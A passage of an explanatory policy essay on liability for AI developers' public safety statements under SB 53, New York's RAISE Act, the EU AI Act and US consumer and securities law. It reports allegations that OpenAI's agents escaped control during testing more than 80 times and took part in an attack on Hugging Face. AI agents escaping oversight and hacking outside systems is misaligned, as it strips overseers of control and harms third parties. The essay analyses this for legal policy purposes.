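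Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* objected that employees would find it too hard to show a danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is a serious obstacle to reporting a dangerous model, but it matters less to an employee who wants to report a lie, who needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* said the California law's major success was to widen the range of problems that employees can report.

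### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act has a higher maximum penalty than SB 53, at $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, but for a narrower set of statements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The EU's whistleblower rules, which protect contractors as well as employees, now cover breaches of the Act.

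| Law | Statements covered | What makes the developer liable | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on IPOs | Registration statement, including the prospectus | A material falsehood or misleading omission, even an innocent one | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price |
| US safe harbor | Listed companies' forecasts, in private lawsuits | A knowing falsehood without meaningful warnings | Investors' losses |
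| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and its management | A material falsehood, unless made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's formal requests | Intentionally or negligently misleading information | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

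A developer could face a far larger penalty for misleading an official in Brussels than for misleading the public in California. The European rule also lets officials ask for a company's internal risk estimates, and the company risks a large fine if it alters them.

### Complaints against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers.

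OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control. The complaint is mainly about a missing assessment, not a false one, so investigators can check it against published documents without knowing what anyone at OpenAI believed. The Midas Project can't itself sue under SB 53. If the attorney general sued and a court counted each model as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

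Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

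In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes misalignment seriously and has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Its spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The case is at an early stage, and California's claims remain allegations.

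Bonta's office focused on OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards, which a court can compare with records of what the company was doing then. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a 2% or a 5% chance of catastrophe counts as "low". The complaint also notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. General warnings may not protect a company from a claim that it gave false assurances about its own tests.

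The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count thousands of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. AI developers may therefore face greater liability under this older consumer law than under SB 53, which was written for them.

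SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the incident at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, did not qualify. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considered the gap a mistake.

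### Warnings as evidence

Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on company leaders' statements, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

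The nonprofits use the executives' warnings to argue that the companies know their work is dangerous. They don't accuse the executives of exaggerating, and write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the suit was filed.

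This illustrates the main objection to liability, that it can punish candour. The nonprofits would have had less to quote from an executive who had never mentioned extinction. Any company lawyer who reads the complaint has a reason to advise the chief executive to stop giving probabilities.

A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised the same worry about the ban on misleading statements, and thought companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, especially when their views were unpopular. Another participant, tlevin, replied that SB 53 probably also requires companies to publish fairly detailed information about such risks, and that if companies can't stay silent, a penalty for lying should do more good than harm. This reply is convincing for mandatory reports, but not for interviews or timelines, which American companies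 can stop giving.

Lawyers can also respond by making disclosures long and vague. A company that lists every conceivable danger is hard to accuse of an omission, but readers can't tell which dangers its managers take seriously. American courts have put some limits on this. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that security problems could harm its business without revealing a serious one it already knew about. A developer might face a similar claim if it warns that its models "could" escape control when it knows that they already have.

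### Protecting honest forecasts

How much liability discourages candid forecasts depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a developer expects an AI system to gain an ability in 24 months but thinks there is a 30% chance it will take more than 36. If the law fined anyone whose forecast was more than a year too early, the developer would face a 30% chance of a fine for publishing its honest forecast. It would probably publish a later date than it expects, or none at all.

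Under a law that punishes only the difference between P and B, this developer would not be liable for publishing a forecast of 24 months, even if the ability took five years to arrive. The *Omnicare* ruling and the good-faith part of SB 53's defence both lean toward this approach. An older SEC rule similarly protects forecasts in official filings if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis.

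Proving what a company believed is difficult. A developer that fears liability may stop writing down its internal estimates, or ask its lawyers to edit them. Legislators could respond by requiring large developers to record a dated estimate before they publish a rating or a timeline, and to keep it for several years. The forecasts developers make under the EU's Code of Practice already partly serve this purpose. Employees could still shade the internal estimate if they expected a court to read it, but many more people would have to cooperate in the deception.

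Punishing only insincere forecasts would also spare promoters who sincerely believe whatever helps the project. Australian law can hold them liable if their forecasts lacked reasonable grounds, but this test also puts honest forecasters at greater risk, because a judge who knows how the project turned out may underestimate how reasonable the forecast seemed at the time. Courts could reduce this risk by examining how the company made its estimate. For example, if the company challenged only the employees who gave worrying answers, a judge could criticise that choice without deciding whether the risk was low.

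None of these rules would stop plaintiffs from quoting sincere warnings, as the nonprofits did. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer is injured on it, American courts generally don't let the customer use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Legislators could protect good-faith warnings in the same way. But a warning is often the best evidence that a company knew about a danger, and excluding it would make it easier for the company to warn the public and continue anyway.
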